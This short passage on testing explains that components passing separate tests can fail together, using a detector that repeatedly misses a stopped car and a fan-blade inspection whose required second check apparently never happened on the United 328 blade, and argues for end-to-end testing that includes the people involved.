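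Three parts that each pass a test can still fail together. For example, a detector with an acceptable miss rate can miss a stopped car in many frames in a row. It is best to write the three parts separately and also test the whole process from image to action. For fan blades, that test should run from the scan to the release of the blade and include the people involved, because the second check that the rules required for the United 328 blade apparently never happened.
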